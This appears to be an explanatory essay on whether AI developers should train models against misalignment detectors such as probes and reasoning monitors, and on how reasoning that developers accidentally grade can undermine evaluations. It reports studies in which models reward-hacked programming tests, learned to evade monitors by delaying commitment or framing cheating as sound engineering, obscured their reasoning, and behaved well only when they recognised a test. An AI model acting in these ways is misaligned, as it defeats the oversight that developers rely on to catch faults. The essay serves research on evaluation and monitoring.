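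If the reward depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning, training could have taught it to leave out whatever lowered its score. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The exposure could also affect later models, since Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones.

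*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts this as one of three incidents. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed too, apparently because Anthropic had not decided clearly whether to avoid it. Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But if only 0.01% contain it, 100 samples would catch the error just 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about 30,000 samples.

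Redwood Research's other suggestion is better for rare errors. Developers can take a finished episode, change only the reasoning, and recalculate the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is influencing training. Developers can automate this check across very many episodes, and the check directly tests for the influence on training that a held-out measurement must not have.

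Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the model's written reasoning, so the damage to that case was limited. It also suspects that other features of Anthropic's training do more than the incidents did to make Claude's reasoning less revealing. The incidents are more worrying as evidence about process, because a developer's statement that it kept a measurement out of training is only as reliable as the checks behind it.

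### Whether the tests could have found a problem

A measurement can be entirely separate from training and still be unable to find the fault. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses the company's alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Different tests could then share the same error, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could pass all of them.

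METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Their engagement began before Anthropic published an update on independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access described there.

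METR's review is an outside reading of Anthropic's evidence, not a separate test of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. If Anthropic's tests all miss the same problem, reviewers who see only the results will struggle to detect it.

Planting known faults is a more direct way to find out what a test can detect, as Anthropic did when it showed its monitor examples of reward hacking. The detection rate applies only to faults like the planted ones, but it helps readers judge whether a clean result means there were no faults or the test missed them.

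### What a report should disclose

Published results often lack basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 reported results for 5,816 AI models. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, the report left out at least one setting that another team would need to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, in about half the cases their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

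Reuel and colleagues propose a reporting standard that covers held-out data, contamination and gaming. However, their online tool collects only information likely to appear in published documents. It does not cover decisions made during the process, such as commitments before a test or changes partway through, which are left to other records. Readers often need to know about those decisions to judge whether a score is circular.

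Anthropic published advice on safety evaluations in November 2026. It recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, documenting the test configuration and checking AI graders against human experts, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. These are good recommendations, but a developer could follow all three and still report a precise, reproducible score on a metric it had trained on. A score counts as evidence that a fix worked only if the report also describes how the measurement and the training were connected.

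| What to disclose | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every way the metric or similar data could have influenced training | Shows whether the score is circular | Anthropic says it does not train directly on its audits but does act on what they find |
| How many methods developers tried, and which scores they saw | Shows how much luck and adaptive reuse could have contributed | The automated researchers scored roughly 150 methods per fault |
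| How they chose the final model or method | Separates validation scores from test scores | The hidden benchmark chose among the top three methods |
| How often the measurement errs, especially where the training metric fails | Shows whether the two share errors | GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91% of the time in Cundy and Gleave's study |
| Known accidental exposure, and how developers looked for it | Shows whether the separation worked in practice | The reward code saw Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of episodes |

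Anthropic's 2026 documents on Mythos Preview disclose more of this than most published evaluations, including facts that weaken the company's case. But Anthropic redacted parts of its discussion of contamination to protect intellectual property. Reviewers with access to the full text can partly make up for this by reporting whether the redacted passages change the conclusion.

The invented company could give readers what they need in a few sentences. It would say that it trained against detector A, tried 12 versions of the penalty and chose one by its flag rate. Fact-checkers who had no part in the training would then read 500 answers from the original model and 500 from the chosen one, and the company would report the results. Suppose they found lies in 20% of the original model's answers and 8% of the chosen model's. The standard error of that 12-point difference is about 2 points, so readers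 could be confident that the chosen model lied less on questions of that kind, even if they didn't trust the detector.

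## Should detectors be used in training?

Many AI safety researchers think that developers should never train on a detector that looks inside a model. The best-known version of this advice is Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), which tells developers to train only on a model's final output, and never on the process that produced it or on a technique for analysing that process. Mowshowitz was writing about an experiment by Baker and colleagues, which had led OpenAI to recommend against putting strong pressure on a model's written reasoning.

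Goodfire, by contrast, wants to steer training while it is under way. It describes ordinary training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and hope their evaluations catch everything they care about. Goodfire's plan set off a public dispute in early 2026.

### The case for keeping detectors out

The argument against training on detectors is that it weakens them as evidence, and good detectors are scarce. A developer who trains on a good detector and has no other detector kept out of training cannot tell whether the training fixed the problem or taught the model to evade detection.

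Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He therefore allows that the training does some good. MacDermott calls such training doomed, though his calculation assumes a test that is easy to circumvent. He was responding to the view that a company that detects misalignment must either pause or train against the detector, although the company could also discard the model.

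John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objects to training on outputs as well. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he considers training models on human ratings of their answers a terrible method. The ratings remove some problems but also reward bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems are harder to find and learn from. Wentworth would rather understand a model's concepts well enough to write a goal directly into it. Nobody can do that yet, and his standard would rule out most of companies' current safety training.

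### Outputs and internals

In a 2026 essay, Neel Nanda argued that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers may train on a model's outputs but not on its written reasoning, and few train on its internals. Nanda sees no principle behind this convention and calls the objection to internals an "isolated demand for rigor", a strict standard applied to only one of several similar options. He also thinks that internals could capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching.

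The charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to Wentworth, who objects to every proxy. Bronson Schoen answered the charge for those who accept training on outputs. A model's internal activations produce its reasoning, and the reasoning leads to the output. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still check the activations. But if a developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, no earlier stage is left to check, and the obvious possibility is that training has disguised the activations.

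Nanda replied that "internals" covers many different tools. If simple linear probes stop working, more complex probes might still work, as might activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept may also keep working when a probe for another fails.

Schoen's ordering gives a reason to treat outputs and internals differently, but an upstream detector can deteriorate even if nobody trains on it. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, cite an experiment in which training on outputs alone taught models to obscure their reasoning, including on other tasks. Wehner and Fritz found tentative evidence of the same problem for probes in their toxicity experiment, so developers should test a held-out detector after training instead of assuming it still works.

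### How much training weakens a detector

Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a higher reward. Nanda infers that training with a detector can work even if the detector can be fooled, as long as fooling it is harder than learning the behaviour the developer wants.

It also matters how the detector's score reaches the weights. In the reinforcement learning that companies commonly use for language models, the update is roughly the average of

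A(y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and A(y) is how far that answer's reward exceeds the average. A probe penalty changes the number A(y), but no gradient passes through the probe itself. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, prove that such a penalty therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to write the same answer with different activations. It can still favour answers that happen to look harmless to the probe.

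One study tested training against a deception probe on programming tasks in which the model could see the test that determined its reward. The model could cheat by writing the expected result straight into the program. Some models trained against the probe learned to present the cheat as sound engineering, which lowered the probe's score. When both the probe penalty and the KL penalty were high enough, the models wrote honest programs. They passed all the tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat, and this held for all four models in the study.

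Ordinary reinforcement learning on these tasks, without a probe penalty, reduced the AUROC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding the penalty did not shift the models' activations any further. The models had apparently come to represent this kind of cheating as honest, and the share of answers that endorsed it rose from 10–40% to 45–65%. A new probe trained on examples from the same tasks still detected the cheating perfectly.

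Models can do worse when honesty can't earn the full reward. Gupta and Jenner set up this situation by rewarding models for harmful answers that escaped a probe. The models learned to evade simple linear probes, though more complex probes resisted evasion. The outcome of training against a detector therefore depends heavily on whether the model can find an honest way to earn the reward. The programming tasks offered one that models could find. Nobody knows how hard it would be to find for a model with a hidden goal that conflicts with its training.

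### How good the detectors are

Nanda also doubts that interpretability has proved reliable enough to use as a final test. He does not yet trust any lie detector, and he regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards as experimental. If he is right, researchers lose little by training on a probe. But the shortage of good detectors could also give them more reason to keep the promising ones out of training.

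Results from later in 2026 are mixed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on records of Gemini agents, some of which contained falsified information. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. A company that monitors millions of conversations would need a low false alarm rate, so these detection rates matter more than the AUROC.

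*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) extends Cundy and Gleave's experiment to a model with 70 billion parameters. Its detectors almost perfectly separated truthful answers from lies the prompt had instructed the model to tell, but their AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.72 for lies the model told without instruction. Developers care mainly about uninstructed lies, which made up less than a tenth of the lies in the test set.

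But *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on falsehoods detect sabotage well, beating the other monitors on SHADE-Arena for two of the three largest models tested. The probes were much less accurate on the smallest model in each family, so the many published experiments that use small models may understate what probes can do. Nanda's doubt was reasonable when he wrote, but it is now harder to maintain for large models. The best probes seem accurate enough to be worth keeping out of training, but not accurate enough for a pass to show that a model is honest.

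### Telling repair from evasion

Zhou and Tao give a clear example of a score that cannot distinguish the two. They used similar programming tasks and a monitor that assumes a cheating model settles on its answer early. The monitor cuts off the model's reasoning at several points and prompts it for an answer each time. The earlier the model settles on its eventual answer, the larger the penalty.

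Three models trained with identical settings apart from the random seed all finished with a median monitor score of zero, but they cheated in 16%, 88% and 94% of their answers. With a version that uses less compute and cuts the reasoning only once, the scores were again zero and the models cheated in 9%, 13% and 93% of answers. The models that cheated most had learned to open with generic planning and filler, so they committed to the cheat only after the cut.

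These monitors were fairly weak (AUROC about 0.75 and 0.73 before training) and the KL penalty was very low, so the experiment doesn't show how often evasion would happen with better monitors. It does show that the same training method can produce both outcomes by chance, so a developer who has seen a method work once still has to check the next model.

Zhou and Tao identified the cheating models by running each program on hidden tests. That weakens the third premise a little, because the measurement kept out of training was an ordinary check of outputs and didn't need to look inside the model. No such check exists for a model that behaves well only while it suspects a test. The case for keeping a detector of internals out of training is therefore much stronger for deliberate deception than for cheating at programming.

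### Training on some detectors and holding out others

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes an intermediate position, recommending that developers train on several different proxies and reserve others for evaluation. It expects that a model which evades one training proxy will probably trigger another. It supports using training to remove sloppy work and reward hacking, but recommends that developers usually not deploy a model they catch scheming.

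The essay also recommends teaching principles over penalising each fault. When a detector flags something, a judge model would describe the misbehaviour in general terms, and the developer would derive a principle from the description and train the model to reason from it. This gives the model less information about what the detector misses. Anthropic's advice data offers some support, because training on it improved behaviour well beyond the situations it covered. The detector still influences training through the choice of principles, but much less directly than a penalty would.

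Some rewards for written reasoning may also be safer than others. The essay cites Kaufmann and colleagues, who ask whether the reward for reasoning conflicts with the reward for the final output. If cheating raises the output reward while a monitor penalises any mention of cheating, the model earns more by cheating without mentioning it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. A reward for clear writing would probably conflict with the output reward much less.

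Whether to train on some detectors and reserve others for evaluation depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a developer has two detectors, each as accurate as the one in MacDermott's example, and 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model. Training on one detector raises that share to 30%, and training on both raises it to 60% if their errors are unrelated. Any detector used in training becomes worthless as evidence. If the two detectors make identical errors, they are equivalent to a single detector.

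| Use of the two tests | Aligned among models that pass, unrelated errors | Average runs per pass, unrelated errors | Aligned among models that pass, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out both | 90% | 11.1 | 50% |
| Train on one, hold out the other | 79% | 2.9 | 30% |
| Train on both | 60% | 1 | 30% |

If the tests' errors are unrelated, splitting the tests gives up 11 percentage points but takes about a quarter as many training runs. That looks like a good trade if each run costs billions of dollars. If the tests make identical errors, the held-out test adds nothing. The gains to 30% and 60% are invented for illustration.

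### Who has to prove what

The essay's readers disagreed about whether developers always need a held-out test. One wrote that developers must have some test they never train on, and that they should not train on anything remotely similar either. The essay's author agreed that such tests are valuable but doubted that a model would behave well in high-stakes situations if its training contained nothing like them. The author pointed out that parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situation just to keep it as a test.

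The author admits that the analogy is imperfect, and it does seem weak. Parents can watch a child for years before the child has much power, whereas a company may deploy a model to millions of users within weeks. Another commenter replied that developers need a held-out measurement to find out whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour, and that giving it up would be a desperate emergency measure. The commenter is right that developers need this evidence, but that doesn't settle how similar the training may be to the test, which is where the author's worry is strongest.

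Schoen worries that companies treat a technique as safe until somebody proves that it hides misbehaviour. One of his examples is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety rules. He complains that OpenAI adopted it without showing that the model's reasoning remains as revealing as before. The essay's author thinks the method is probably fine, because it teaches reasoning and answers that agree with each other. A commenter with access to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from before its safety training reported that these versions used far less of the strange, repetitive wording seen in the final model's reasoning, but noted that this doesn't prove the safety training was the cause.

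Nanda thinks outsiders could easily show that a technique hides misbehaviour, and says he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. He doesn't think this would be enough to condemn the technique. The critic would also have to show that the technique fails at its purpose, or that the interpretability tool it breaks was useful.

The two sides are partly talking about different activities. A small experiment on an open model endangers nobody, and demanding proof of safety beforehand would prevent researchers from collecting the evidence both sides want. But a company that uses a detector to train a model for release profits from the result and knows details of the training that outsiders often don't. It seems fair to expect the company to show that some other measurement still works before it calls the model safe.

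### Steven Byrnes's exception

Steven Byrnes accepts the argument against using interpretability to train today's language models, but defends research on a different kind of system. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) uses human compassion as an example. People can feel distress merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's model of the world, much as a probe penalty responds to activations.

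Byrnes argues that people don't learn to hide their beliefs from their own reward system because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while rewards change desires. The unpleasant feeling of learning that a friend is suffering may make someone want to help, but it doesn't directly change their belief that the friend is suffering. A language model has no such division, because the weights that determine its goals also determine what the detector reads. A penalty based on the detector can therefore change both.

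He later added the caveat that if the system happens upon a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward will still make it repeat that plan. The same indirect pressure led models to evade probes in the programming experiments. Separating beliefs from desires would remove only the direct pressure, and nobody has shown how to do that in a language model. One reader suggested restricting the updates to chosen parts of the network. Byrnes calls his approach only "not-obviously-doomed", which is a reason to research it further but not to train current models on detectors.

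### What a lost detector costs

Most people in this dispute accept that training on a detector makes it less informative, and that some other measurement should be kept out of training. They disagree about how strongly detectors' errors are correlated, how easily a model learns to evade a detector during training, and how much a developer loses when a detector stops working. Someone who expects correlated errors, easy evasion and no replacement detectors will consider the training reckless, while someone who expects the opposite will see only a modest risk. The three disagreements are factual, and the answers probably differ between detectors.

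Some evidence suggests that developers can repair a detector that a model has learned to evade. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks while hiding this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Further training to make the reasoning more informative raised this to 54.5%, although the monitor then also flagged 20.1% of the answers that didn't cheat. Hidden tests confirmed which programs cheated, so the monitor did catch a larger share of the real cheating. But the recovery was only partial, and a developer has to notice the loss before trying to repair it.

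When a detector is used in training, the loss of a warning sign can be hard to notice. Redwood Research gives a hypothetical example in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which concerns an OpenAI training error. Suppose a model mentions misaligned goals in one in a thousand of the answers that one grader scores, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without otherwise changing its reasoning. A general score for how revealing the reasoning is would not change, but the most important warning sign would be gone. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely.

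### Training on one detector and testing the others

A reader of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed an experiment to measure the correlation directly. Researchers would collect several methods of detecting misalignment and train a model against one. They would then measure how much the misbehaviour declines and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what remains. Repeating this for each method would show which detectors a developer can safely keep for evaluation when training on another.

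The experiment needs a control copy of the model trained without the penalty, because probes can deteriorate during ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers should also try several penalty strengths, because a model that stops misbehaving completely gives the other detectors no misbehaviour to detect.

No published study seems to have run the whole experiment, though several have run parts of it. Wehner and Fritz came closest, because they also tested held-out probes. When they trained on ten probes, the held-out ones reached an AUROC of 0.99. But they studied toxicity, which is easy to see in the output, and tested only one small model and one kind of held-out detector. Zhou and Tao applied their early-commitment score to models trained against a probe, and the score stayed high, as it was for a model trained without a monitor. This is little evidence about correlation, because the probe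 was applied to the wrong part of the text and put almost no pressure on the models.

The proposal suggests using a benchmark of models with planted faults, apparently *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked, which amounts to training against the simplest detection method. An AI investigator then looked for the behaviours with other tools and had more difficulty when the training against confession was better. Errors therefore seem to be somewhat correlated, even between methods as different as asking a model directly and investigating it with other tools.

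The training was meant to preserve each hidden behaviour, so the study can't show how often a penalty would have removed it. But Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the investigator, so another team could train against one of the tools to try to remove the behaviour, then check what the other tools still detect.
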